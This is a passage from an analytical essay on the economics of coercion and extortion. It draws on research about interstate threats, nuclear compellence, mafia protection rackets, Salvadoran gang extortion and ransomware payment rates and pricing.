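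### The promise to stop

Every demand for payment also contains a promise that the harm won't happen if the target pays. If Bob thinks there is a probability r that Alice presses the button even after he pays, he should pay only if

p − r > (1 − r)m/D.

The factor is 1 − r because a press after Bob pays destroys only what he has left.

He may think that he has a 60% chance of losing everything if he refuses and a 58% chance if he pays. Paying would then reduce his risk by only two percentage points. On average he would be left with $3,780 if he paid and $4,000 if he refused, so he should keep his $1,000. Further demands also make paying less worthwhile, because they raise the total price of giving in above m.

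Alice may be tempted to break her promise once Bob has paid, because she still has the button and keeping her word means giving up whatever she could have made by asking again. According to *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails, whereas someone who makes a promise loses something when it succeeds. Ransomware groups, which lock or steal files for money, sometimes break such promises.

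Reid Pauly calls the resulting conflict the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, says that coercers undermine the accompanying assurance when they make their threats more credible and severe. Alice's timer could avoid the dilemma if it reliably switched itself off when the money arrived. Mobilising an army doesn't avoid it, because the army is still at the border after the target has complied.

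*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) applies the argument to the United States, whose threats ought to be highly credible but often fail. In 2002 and 2003, Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply with American demands if he expected Washington to remove him anyway. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, gave up his nuclear programme after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances in 2003 that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime, which probably made later assurances of this kind less credible.

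Researchers tested the idea in a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about a hypothetical dispute in which China made demands of the United States. The scenarios varied in how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past after others complied. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Respondents were more willing to go along with the demands when both the threats and the assurances were credible. Survey respondents are not in the position of a cabinet in a crisis, but the experiment directly measured whether people believed the assurances, which historical data can only suggest.

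### Why strong threateners might fail more often

In the autumn of 1939, Stalin demanded territory from Finland to protect Leningrad from a German attack, including several islands and a naval base on the Hanko peninsula. At one point, Soviet negotiators went over a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns might give up an island. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on November 30. Finland eventually ceded more than Stalin had first demanded, but the war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

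In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser uses this crisis to introduce a model in which one state demands part of something another state owns, and a refusal means war over all of it. If the threatening state knows exactly how much the target would concede to avoid war, it demands that much and always gets it. Power then affects the size of the demand but not the rate of success.

Suppose instead that the threatener has a 70% chance of winning a war that would cost it 5% of the prize. War would cost a tough target 10% of the prize and a weak one 20%. The threatener can demand 80%, which either type would accept, or 90%, which only a weak target would accept. Sechser's formula implies that it should demand 90% if it thinks the target is less than 40% likely to be tough. That threat fails whenever the target turns out to be tough, even though neither side has made a mistake.

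Weak targets are harder to coerce when another dispute may follow, because refusing now can make them look tough and lead to a smaller demand next time. In this example, a weak target refuses any demand above 85% if there is an even chance of a second dispute over something equally valuable.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that this is why strong states' threats often fail. A threatener could compensate the target for its loss of reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but he argues that strong states tend to underestimate that loss and so compensate too little. Cebul et al. have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve reputation. The target expects the strong state to make intolerable demands later whatever the target does, so it may as well keep what it has for now. Both accounts predict more resistance when further demands look likely. Cebul et al.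 report that Sechser later found more resistance to threateners that were nearby, had attacked the target before or could project power over long distances, though he acknowledged that his data couldn't prove that fear of future demands was the reason.

### Threats between states

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) provides the main evidence on how often such threats work. It covers 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another change something material, such as its control of territory, and threatened military force to get it. Sechser left out threats made during wars, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and cases in which a state had already seized what it wanted. He kept bluffs and ultimatums probably designed to be rejected, since a target often couldn't have recognised them at the time.

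The target complied fully in 87 episodes, or 41%.

| Episodes in which the threatener | Full compliance | Full compliance in the other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| had higher military spending than the target | 59 of 163 (36.2%) | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |
| had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 6 of 33 (18.2%) | 81 of 177 (45.8%) |
| mobilised or made a show of force | 81 of 162 (50.0%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
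| was a democracy | 26 of 65 (40.0%) | 61 of 145 (42.1%) |

The success of threats with a show of force fits the idea that a verbal threat alone is easy to make without meaning it. The failure rate of militarily stronger threateners fits the argument of *Goliath's Curse*. Democracies did no better than other states, which counts against the theory that elected leaders make more believable threats because voters punish them for backing down. These comparisons cover one factor at a time, as Sechser says, and states that mobilise may simply be the ones that care most about the dispute.

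### Do nuclear weapons help?

Nuclear weapons have an enormous D and an enormous k, so they are a good test of whether destructive power is enough for a threat to succeed. "Standoffs", a chapter in Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), uses the same dataset but defines success more strictly, requiring the target to meet every demand without the threatener using force. Nuclear-armed threateners succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. After adjusting for conventional power, the stakes and other factors, the estimated rates were 29% and 41%, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of warheads made no difference either.

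Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats lack credibility when the aim is to take something, because the weapons are poor tools for seizing territory or rescuing hostages, using them would provoke a severe international backlash, and the threatener's survival is rarely at stake. Nuclear states also seem to have made little use of Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. They mobilised or made shows of force in 78% of cases, compared with 74% for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders would rather keep control of a crisis than gamble with it.

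The dataset has only ten successes by nuclear-armed threateners, and these came from seven crises because some threats came from more than one threatener. Only two of the crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved even an implied threat of nuclear attack. Hardly anyone has tried explicit nuclear blackmail, so the dataset provides little evidence of how well it works.

Other scholars find that nuclear weapons do help. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal concluded in 2009 that nuclear states tend to prevail in crises even when they don't use their weapons, and Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that such studies draw on the most widely used data on crises, which are the wrong data for this question because roughly 85% of the crises in them contain no coercive threat. The 1964 hostage rescue in Congo, for example, is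 listed as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though neither had threatened the other. Studies of coercion also often count the 1991 Gulf War as a success, though Iraq had rejected the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's data also involve judgement calls. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley uses the Cuban missile crisis to question whether some of their findings depend on arbitrary decisions about which state to label the challenger. There are only ten successes, so relabelling a few cases could change the results noticeably. Sechser and Fuhrmann also measure whether a stated demand worked, while their opponents measure who came out ahead. The opponents' measure is closer to what matters for shares of influence, but it mixes threats with brute force.

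### Threats that nobody needs to make

The success rates of threats can mislead because states don't make threats at random. Imagine that a strong state and a weak state each have 100 disputes. In 70 of the strong state's disputes, the other side gives way without being threatened, knowing what would happen otherwise. The strong state makes threats in the other 30, against the most stubborn opponents, and succeeds in six. The weak state gets its way without a threat in 10 disputes, makes threats in the other 90 and succeeds in 36. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 20% for the strong state and 40% for the weak one, although the strong state got what it wanted in 76 disputes and the weak one in only 46.

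In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling wrote that some threats are persuasive even if unspoken, while others have to be made persuasive. Sechser's dataset excludes implicit demands to make sure that both sides understood what was at stake. That is sensible for studying why threats fail, but it leaves out extortion through unspoken demands, which takes the least effort.

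Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this problem in several ways. Nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership less often than non-nuclear states' demands did (51% compared with 72%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if nuclear states made threats only over unusually difficult issues. Many of the nuclear states' failed threats were over things the target could have conceded without much harm to its security, such as the American hostages in Tehran. A statistical model that estimated both whether a threat would occur and whether it would succeed gave similar results. These checks make it less likely that hard cases explain the low success rate. They are weaker evidence about silent concessions, because the data don't include states that gave way before anyone threatened them.

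Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that nuclear weapons should have little further effect on how a crisis ends if both sides already took them into account when deciding whether to enter it. If they didn't, a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help the threatener. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time, and that the successes generally fit those conditions.

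Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. A threatener that expects a refusal may make no threat, as Alice does under backward induction, so threats likely to fail never enter the data. A success rate also leaves out the size of the demand. A state that demands 90% of a disputed territory and gets it a third of the time gains more from its threats than one that demands 20% and always gets it, although the first state has to back down or fight in the other two thirds of cases.

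## How far can repeated demands shift shares, and what limits them?

A threatener that can't get half of everything at once may get there in small steps. Suppose a group with 1% of all resources demands, and gets, 2% of the other side's remaining resources each round. The first transfer is 1.98 percentage points, which almost triples the group's share. The group has 19% after ten rounds, just over half after 34, and 87% after 100.

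If the group could destroy everything the target has, a target that thinks only about the current round should pay whenever it sees more than a 2% chance of execution. A target that looks ahead should be more stubborn, because it also counts future payments. If it gives a loss 10% less weight for each round of delay, the whole series of payments is equivalent to losing 17% of what it has today, so it should pay only if it thinks execution is more than 17% likely. If it gives a loss only 1% less weight per round, the threshold is 67%. Both figures assume that one refusal settles the matter. Repeated demands therefore work best on targets who are short-sighted or who believe that each demand is the last.

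How far the group can get also depends on its weapon. If carrying out the threat would also destroy the group, it has little to lose at first, but what it would lose, k, grows with every payment it receives. Under Nash's formula, the payment falls to zero once the two sides hold equal shares, because each then has as much to lose as the other. To get past 50%, the group needs a weapon that spares its own holdings.

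The figure of 34 rounds also assumes that nobody produces or uses up anything. The table shows what happens without that assumption.

| Assumption | Rounds until the sides are level | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| No growth and no spending | 34 | Total resources stay the same |
| Both sides grow at the same rate | 34 | Both may get richer in absolute terms |
| The target grows 5% a round and the threatener doesn't grow | Never | The threatener's share levels off at about 41% |
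| The threatener uses up half of each payment on making threats | 54 | A third of all resources disappear |
| Both sides would grow 3% a round, but extortion cuts the target's growth to 1% | 27 | Both sides end up poorer than if the target had kept growing at 3% |

If the target pays 2% of its holdings each round, it has to outgrow the threatener by about 4% a round to keep the threatener below half forever. Starting from 50 each, one payment leaves the threatener with 51 and the target with 49, and the target needs about 4% more growth than the threatener to close that gap.

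Discouraging the target's production raises the threatener's share, because the target falls behind faster, but it also leaves the threatener with fewer resources. If all resources were worth 100 at the start, the threatener in the last row has 76 after 27 rounds, compared with 95 if the target had kept growing at 3%.

### Roving and settled extortionists

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government around this loss. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) contrasts "roving bandits", who steal and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles down and has a monopoly on theft. Roving bandits have no reason to leave anything behind, since the next gang would take it, so people stop investing and soon there is little left to steal. A stationary bandit takes a regular share as a tax, so he gains from anything that makes his victims more productive.

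Suppose a street of shops would produce $100,000 a year if nobody took anything, and each percentage point of output that an extortionist takes reduces output by $1,000. A demand for 10% brings in $9,000, a demand for 50% brings in the maximum of $25,000, and a demand for 90% brings in only $9,000. At 50%, the extortionist would pay for street lighting if each dollar spent on it added more than two dollars to output. The shopkeepers still do badly, because they keep only $25,000 and produce $50,000 less than they would if nobody took anything.

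The settled bandit holds back only if he expects to stay. If he expects to be gone in five years, he does better to seize a workshop worth $100,000 than to collect $10,000 a year in tax from it. An insecure ruler or a gang leader who expects arrest may therefore behave like a roving bandit.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats settled rulers as profit maximisers, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. The objection is especially important for influence because an extortionist who raises his demand from 50% to 90% loses $16,000 a year, but his share of the street's output rises to 90%. An extortionist who wanted income would stop at 50%, while one who wanted to dominate the street might not.

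### Several extortionists and one target

Now suppose two gangs make demands on the same street, and each chooses its demand while taking the other's as given. Each will take a third of output. Production falls to about $33,000, the gangs get about $22,000 between them, and the shops keep $11,000. A single gang would have collected more than the two combined and left the shops with more than twice as much. Two gangs do worse because each ignores the income its demands cost the other.

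Rivalry can also be wasteful because gangs have to spend money on it. *Extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1998) models gangs that extort money from shops, and finds that most of the harm comes from the long-run loss of production and from destruction of property. Some destruction happens even when everyone behaves rationally, because a gang doesn't know exactly what a shop is worth. An earlier version of the paper also stresses wasteful competition for extortion income. Gangs that look ahead often waste less than short-sighted ones, though not always. More police protection can lead gangs to increase their activity to make up for lost payments.

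Kumar and Skaperdas (2007), in *On the Economics of Organized Crime*, conclude that competition, which economists normally welcome, is harmful when the competitors are predators. But competition may not always increase what victims pay. Gangs often fight for exclusive control of a street instead of sharing it, and members who are fighting can't collect money, so peace between gangs could be bad for their victims.

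### When El Salvador's gangs stopped fighting

In March 2016, El Salvador's two main gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, unexpectedly announced that they would respect each other's territory. They set up a 12-member committee to settle disputes, and the country's homicide rate fell by nearly half. In *Market Structure and Extortion* (2024), Brown, Montero and colleagues used the pact to study how the rivalry had affected extortion.

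The data came from a wholesale distributor whose drivers had to pay gangs before making deliveries. The driver met a gang representative and called the company's security team, which confirmed and recorded the amount. The records cover 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019. The average payment was about $8, and a truck that paid at all paid about $16 a day, roughly half the cost of the driver's labour. The average trip delivered goods worth almost $3,500, so the gangs were taking about half a percent of the goods' value.

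Brown and colleagues compared municipalities where both gangs had been committing homicides with municipalities where one gang had committed nearly all of them, because the pact could change little where a gang already had a monopoly. Payments in the two groups followed similar trends before the pact, but afterwards payments in the contested municipalities rose by about 22% relative to the others. The standard error is almost 10 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger, though most other versions of the analysis gave figures between 17% and 30%.

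The gangs asked for more each time rather than collecting more often, and arrests for gang-related threats rose while arrests for other threats didn't. Household incomes and spending showed no clear change, so richer customers probably don't explain the increase. Brown and colleagues think the gangs moved members from fighting each other to watching and threatening their targets. Before the pact, payments were higher where the gangs competed, probably because gangs fight hardest over the places where extortion pays best. A simple comparison of places would therefore have wrongly suggested that competition raises payments.

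The distributor lost little because it kept making the same deliveries and raised its margin by about 12% on those nearest to the payments, recovering nearly a dollar for each extra dollar it paid. Pharmacies' drug prices rose by about 8%, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses treated with those drugs rose by about 9%. A target that can pass on the cost has less reason to refuse, even if its customers would prefer that it did. By a rough estimate, the cost of the extra extortion cancelled much, and possibly all, of the benefit from fewer killings.

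Brown and colleagues also checked whether a police programme affected payments. They estimated a small reduction, but too imprecisely to rule out no effect. They found no sign of the increase that Konrad and Skaperdas thought possible.

### Protection money in Sicily

The Sicilian Mafia is closer to Olson's settled bandit. Businesses pay it a regular sum, the *pizzo*, often monthly. Balletta and Lavezzi (2023), in *The economics of extortion*, matched payments recorded mainly in court documents with the accounts of 120 companies. Excluding one payment of about €14,000, the average was €577 a month.

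The Mafia takes a much larger share from small firms than from large ones. The median payment was more than 40% of operating profits in the smallest quarter of firms, compared with about 2% in the largest quarter. Small firms may hide more of their profits, but a rough correction for this still leaves their payments at 28%. State taxes took about 40% from firms of every size, so the Mafia and the state together took around 70% from the smallest.

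Balletta and Lavezzi argue that this pattern arises because the Mafia can observe a firm's size, for example by counting shop windows, but not how productive the firm is. If demands rose steeply with size, productive firms would stay small to avoid them, and the Mafia would have less to take. It therefore charges a nearly flat fee, which ruins some small firms and leaves large ones with most of their profits. In their model, a Mafia with full information would take all of every firm's profits.

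In the data on Mafia extortion, a firm with a hundred times the assets of another pays only about 1.6 times as much. Payments rise faster with size in construction and transport, perhaps because the Mafia is heavily involved in those industries and so knows more about what firms can afford. The Salvadoran gangs also seem to have lacked this information. They rarely looked inside the trucks, and the distributor paid only about 3% more in extortion on a delivery worth twice as much.

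This seriously limits the example of the 1% group, which could take 2% of the target's resources because it knew how much the target had. A nearly flat fee takes a very small share of the wealth of the richest targets, who have most of the resources. An extortionist who could see their accounts, or who had software that estimated their wealth well enough, would not face the same limit.

The total sums extorted are also small compared with a region's wealth. *Resisting the Extortion Racket* (Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that extortion takes 1.4% of Sicily's GDP each year. If wealth is about five times GDP, that is less than 0.3% of wealth. A group that started with 1% of the wealth and saved everything it extorted would need about 240 years to own as much as everyone else combined, assuming both sides' wealth grew at the same rate.

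Extortion can cost the economy much more than the extortionist earns. *Uncovering Illegal and Underground Economies* (Piemontese, 2020) estimates that the mafia in Northern Italy takes between 0.5% and 5% of the output of the firms it extorts. Because extortion also pushes resources towards less productive uses, the estimated loss to the whole economy is between 0.6% and 8% of value added. Balletta and Lavezzi describe a similar problem in Sicily, where the pizzo (protection money) keeps small firms from reinvesting their profits and building up collateral for loans.

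### Businesses that refused together

In June 2004, a few young activists covered Palermo with stickers saying that a people who pay the pizzo (protection money) have no dignity. They founded Addiopizzo ("goodbye, pizzo"), which in 2006 published a list of more than 100 businesses that publicly refused to pay. By May 2012, the list had about 820 entries. Addiopizzo asks consumers to shop at these businesses and, according to its *What we do*, offers free help to victims of extortion. About 10,000 citizens joined the campaign, according to Gunnarson's *Changing the Game*.

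Refusing to pay alone can be dangerous. Sicilians still remember Libero Grassi, a businessman who reported his extortionists and was then murdered. Joining a public list of businesses that refuse to pay gives some protection, since an attack on a member would attract the police. At least one mafioso has given this as a reason for leaving members alone. But local newspapers have reported intimidation of members, and in one case neighbours boycotted a bakery because it had joined.

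Battisti and colleagues compared 150 Palermo companies that joined with 483 that didn't. Companies with more assets were less likely to join, as one would expect if they feared arson. Older companies were also less likely to join, perhaps because their ties to the Mafia went back further. Companies that had more employees or spent more on staff were more likely to join, as were those in better-educated districts, where shoppers may have been more willing to support them. Battisti and colleagues conclude that owners weigh what they could lose and gain by refusing. The comparison can't directly show who pays, because a few companies joined to hide their links to the Mafia and some that never joined may never have paid.

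How much Addiopizzo reduced extortion is less clear. *The change in social norms in the Mafia's territories* (2020) credits the campaign with reducing payments in Palermo, where paying had become a social norm that laws alone couldn't change. But Battisti and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate, made six years after the campaign began, that more than 80% of the city's firms and shops were paying. *Social change and anti-mafia movements* (2019) mapped extortion and membership across the city's districts and found marked differences between them, but it describes its data as problematic.

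*Coordinating against the Mafia*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, describes preliminary evidence that many member firms don't publicise their membership, and that members underestimate how many of their neighbours have joined. Secrecy may be safer for each firm, but it makes refusal look less common than it is. Researchers planned a field experiment to test whether better information would help, but the pandemic stopped it, and all the shops that had agreed to take part closed permanently.

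### What the payments buy

Extortion income adds to a group's share of resources only if the group keeps it. Much of the Mafia's income seems to go on running costs. *Shaping mafia power through extortion* (Scaglione and Punzo, 2025) describes a common fund that pays for routine operations and supports members and their families. This spending uses up the clan's money, but it also gives families who depend on the fund a reason to stay loyal, which helps the clan make its next threat.

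Such spending increases influence only if it makes later demands larger. In the earlier example, the 1% group needed 54 rounds to catch up if it used half of each payment just to keep its demand at 2%. If the same spending also lets it raise its demand by a tenth of a percentage point each round, through better weapons or information, it catches up after 31 rounds, sooner than if it had saved every payment and kept asking for 2%. El Salvador's gangs became better able to extort without investing this way, because the pact freed members they already had.

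Scaglione and Punzo report that in the 1970s and 1980s the Mafia took large sums from a few targets, especially in construction, and charged a fixed 3% on public works. From the 1990s it asked for less but tried to make everyone pay. They cite research by Letizia Paoli suggesting that the amount often matters less to the Mafia than the show of submission. Collecting also trains new members and creates contacts in business that can lead to politicians and officials. These are forms of influence that the clan's share of resources doesn't measure.

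Police pressure and public refusal have since made it harder for the Mafia to impose the pizzo by force. Scaglione and Punzo find that the Mafia has partly turned to arrangements in which a business pays and gets something useful in return. Some of these are closer to trade than to extortion, and the harm may fall mainly on competitors who have no such arrangement. Refusal can therefore reduce the Mafia's income from threats more than it reduces the Mafia's influence.

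## What does ransomware show about who pays and how much?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files. The attacker holds the key needed to read them and sells it to the victim, usually for cryptocurrency. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) recounts that researchers built a working example in 1996, but the crime became widespread only after 2013, when the CryptoLocker attack collected its ransoms in Bitcoin. Several companies that handle these attacks now regularly publish figures on who pays and how much, while nobody publishes such figures for Mafia extortion.

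### Locked files and stolen files

Once the files are locked, the attacker can carry out its threat just by keeping the key if the victim refuses to pay. The cost of execution, k, is therefore close to zero, and the victim has no reason to doubt the threat. Most of the attacker's cost is c, the cost of breaking in. But the harm has already begun when the demand arrives, and the victim can't recover the lost days of business even if it gets the key.

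Threatening to publish stolen files is closer to Alice's threat, because the victim can carry on working and most of the harm comes only if the attacker posts the files. Posting them takes little effort, so this threat is also easy to believe. The attacker's promise to delete the files is harder to believe than a promise to supply a decryption key, because the victim can test a key the same day but can never check that the attacker has deleted every copy.

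Many attackers do both, which is known as double extortion. Suppose losing its files for good would cost a firm $500,000, and it thinks a key has a 90% chance of working. The key is worth $450,000 to the firm. Suppose publication would cost it another $300,000, and it puts the chance of publication at 90% if it refuses and 50% if it pays. Silence is then worth 40% of $300,000, or $120,000. The firm would pay up to $570,000 for both, but with good backups it would pay only up to $120,000. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) gives this as the reason attackers took up data theft. As backups improved, fewer victims needed a key, and attackers wanted something else to sell them. (Coveware helps victims respond to attacks and negotiate.)

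### Why firms make too few backups

In the model by Laszka and colleagues, organisations choose how much effort to put into backups, while an attacker chooses how hard to try and what ransom to demand. A victim pays if

m ≤ L/b,

where L measures the data it stands to lose and b is its backup effort, roughly how often it makes backups. A firm that backs up twice as often loses half as much work, so it will pay at most half as much. A firm that expects to pay a low ransom has no extra reason to make backups, because it can buy its data back.

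Backups also protect other organisations, because they lower the ransom an attacker can charge, and an attacker gives up when ransoms no longer cover its costs. The paper's numerical example has 100 identical organisations. If a unit of backup effort costs 0.75, organisations acting alone choose an effort between 2.4 and 2.8, and attacks stop being profitable at about 2.9. Everyone would benefit if all the organisations raised their effort to that level, but none has a reason to do so alone, because the attacker's decision also depends on the other 99. Laszka and colleagues find that this gap remains even when organisations give full weight to future losses.

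Backups can also shift attacks to other targets. If hospitals have more to lose than universities, the attacker in the model concentrates on hospitals, and universities become safer. Better backups at hospitals would shift attacks toward universities. Backups don't prevent leaks, so they deter only extortion that relies on encryption.

Fang, Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Should the Ransomware be Paid?*, drop the assumption that paying always gets the files back. In their model, the victim can't tell whether the attacker will send a key or just take the money. They find that whether a backup leaves the victim better off depends on its cost. They also suggest that fake ransomware, whose makers never meant to return anything, may be more common than people expect because it can be profitable.

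### Setting the price

Suppose the most that each victim would pay is spread evenly between zero and $1 million. An attacker that has to charge everyone the same makes the most by asking for $500,000. Half of the victims pay, so it makes an average of $250,000 per victim. If it knew each victim's limit, it could ask for slightly less than that, everyone would pay, and its average would nearly double. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova analysed this kind of price discrimination in ransomware in 2017. A low payment rate can therefore mean that attackers are asking for a lot without knowing who can afford it, and not necessarily that victims have become more stubborn.

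Ransomware attackers seem to adjust their demands to the victim's revenue. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is based on a survey, commissioned by the security company Sophos, of 2,158 organisations in 17 countries that had suffered an attack in the previous year. Among those whose data the attackers had encrypted, the median demand was about $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. The larger demand was a smaller share of a year's revenue, at most 0.11% compared with at least 0.28% for the small organisations. The Sicilian Mafia's prices rise much less with a firm's size, which may be because an attacker inside a firm's network can often read accounts that the Mafia can't see.

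The pattern isn't consistent, though. Organisations with revenue between $250 million and $500 million faced a median demand of $1.37 million, more than twice the median for the next revenue band up.

Victims who pay usually pay most of what the attacker asks. The median payment was 90% of the demand, and 18% of payers paid more than the original demand. In October 2026, someone leaked the chats of the Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang that steals files from American law firms without encrypting anything. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes a negotiation in which the gang mocked an opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero". The figures in later entries rose in steps to $3.5 million, and the records then list a $6 million deal.

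Victims that badly need their systems back also seem more likely to pay. In the Sophos survey, 72% of local and state governments with encrypted data paid, compared with 32% of retailers. Sophos suggests that public bodies are under more pressure to restore services quickly, while retailers may be more willing to wait.

### Attacks as lottery tickets

Many attackers don't study their victims before breaking in. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) treats each attack as a lottery ticket that costs c and wins m with probability q, so attacking is profitable as long as qm is greater than c. Galinkin puts c at $4,200, which covers the ransomware, access to a network and a program to install the ransomware. If 54% of attacks succeed in encrypting data and 56% of those victims pay, about 30% of attacks earn a ransom. With an average payment of $170,404, an attack brings in about $51,500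 on average, or 12 times what it costs, so payment rates could fall a long way before attackers had a financial reason to stop.

The model leaves out the risk of arrest, and $4,200 is far too low for some recent attacks. Coveware describes how early gangs wrote their own software and negotiated for themselves, while later ones paid other criminals for access, data storage and call centres to harass victims. One gang offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom for access to the corporation's network. The Silent Ransom Group sent people disguised as IT staff into offices, and its apparent leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable.

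### How many victims pay?

The share of Coveware's cases that ended in payment fell from about 85% in 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, though not steadily. It was down to 28% in early 2024 and then rose for a while (Paganini, 2025, *Ransomware payments hit record low*). It reached another record low in the second quarter of 2026 (Coveware, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*). It rose slightly in the third quarter, when nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment (Coveware, 2026, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*).

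Other companies count differently. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures from GuidePoint, a security firm that negotiates for victims. *Ransomware payments at record low* (Computing) gives figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments and compares them with the attacks gangs claim.

| Source | Cases counted | Share that paid |
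|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2025 | Its own cases | 23% (19% for data theft alone) |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | A record low (15% for data theft alone) |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | A little over 20% |
| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations | Just under 21% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Attacks claimed by gangs | 28.8% |
| Sophos, early 2026 | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 48% |

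Sophos's payment rate differs from the others partly because it leaves out victims whose data wasn't encrypted. Attackers encrypted data in only 56% of the attacks in its survey, so payers make up about 27% of all victims surveyed. But victims stopped most of the other attacks before any data was encrypted, and few firms would hire a negotiator after that.

Coveware found encryption in nearly nine out of ten incidents in the third quarter of 2025, so its clients with encrypted data must have paid only about 23% of the time, half the rate in the Sophos survey. At least for that quarter, then, little of the remaining gap can come from Coveware's cases of data theft alone, where victims have less reason to pay. Expert advice may account for some of it, since Coveware's clients have someone telling them what a payment is likely to achieve.

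The sources also disagree about the trend. Chainalysis, like Coveware, shows a steep fall in the payment rate, from 78.9% in 2022. But in the Sophos surveys, the share of organisations paying to recover encrypted data rose from 26% in 2020 to 56% in 2024, and has since fallen only to 48%. The popular claim that victims have stopped paying is based mainly on the companies' casework and on Chainalysis's comparison with claimed attacks.

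That comparison also has a weakness, because gangs can exaggerate how many attacks they carry out. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the payment rate fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, so some of the apparent rise in refusals may just reflect the rise in claims. Total ransoms fell by only 8%. These figures imply the number of payments fell by about a third and the average payment rose by about a third.

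All of these companies benefit if customers believe that their kind of help works, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, and Sophos sells security products. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the insurer Cowbell credits better negotiation and claims handling for a fall of about 44% in its average ransom payments between 2022 and 2025. Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) cautions that its figures come from observed casework, not a representative sample of the market.

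### What does an attack earn?

A lower payment rate doesn't reduce attackers' income if the average payment grows enough to make up for it. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of Coveware's cases ended in payment and the mean payment was $376,941, or about $87,000 per case. A year later, a little over 20% paid a mean of $1,025,278, which raised income per case to more than $200,000. In the second quarter of 2026, the mean payment was $1,880,612, so income per case would have been below $87,000 only if fewer than 5% had paid.

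| Quarter | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $591,988 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $680,081 | $300,750 |
| Q2 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

These means depend on a few large payments. In the second quarter of 2026, the mean almost tripled while the median halved, and Coveware attributes much of the jump to the Silent Ransom Group's campaign against law firms. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) had already linked the higher mean in the first quarter to data theft from large enterprises. The percentages Coveware published for the second quarter fit a total of 99 cases, which would mean fewer than 23 payers. Among 20 payers, a single $6 million payment adds $300,000 to the mean and hardly moves the median. With so few cases, the rates are also uncertain,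 and a change of four points between quarters could easily be chance.

The share of GuidePoint's clients who paid a ransom fell within a year from 50% of 18 cases in one quarter to about 21% of 29 cases in a later one, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. The attackers' average income per case, including cases where the client paid nothing, therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000, though only about six clients paid in the later quarter.

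Chainalysis's total is a better guide to the whole business. The company estimates that victims paid $820 million in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024, and expects that the 2025 figure may exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments. So total income was roughly flat, although the payment rate had more than halved.

Attackers have also made up for refusals by attacking more often, which in Galinkin's lottery analogy means buying more tickets as each becomes less likely to win. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026.

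### Paying for silence

Data theft gives the best evidence on threats that do little damage before the demand. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the CL0P gang repeatedly exploited a flaw in widely used business software to steal files from many organisations at once. The last column is the number of organisations affected multiplied by Coveware's estimate of the share that paid.

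| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | More than 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded | – |

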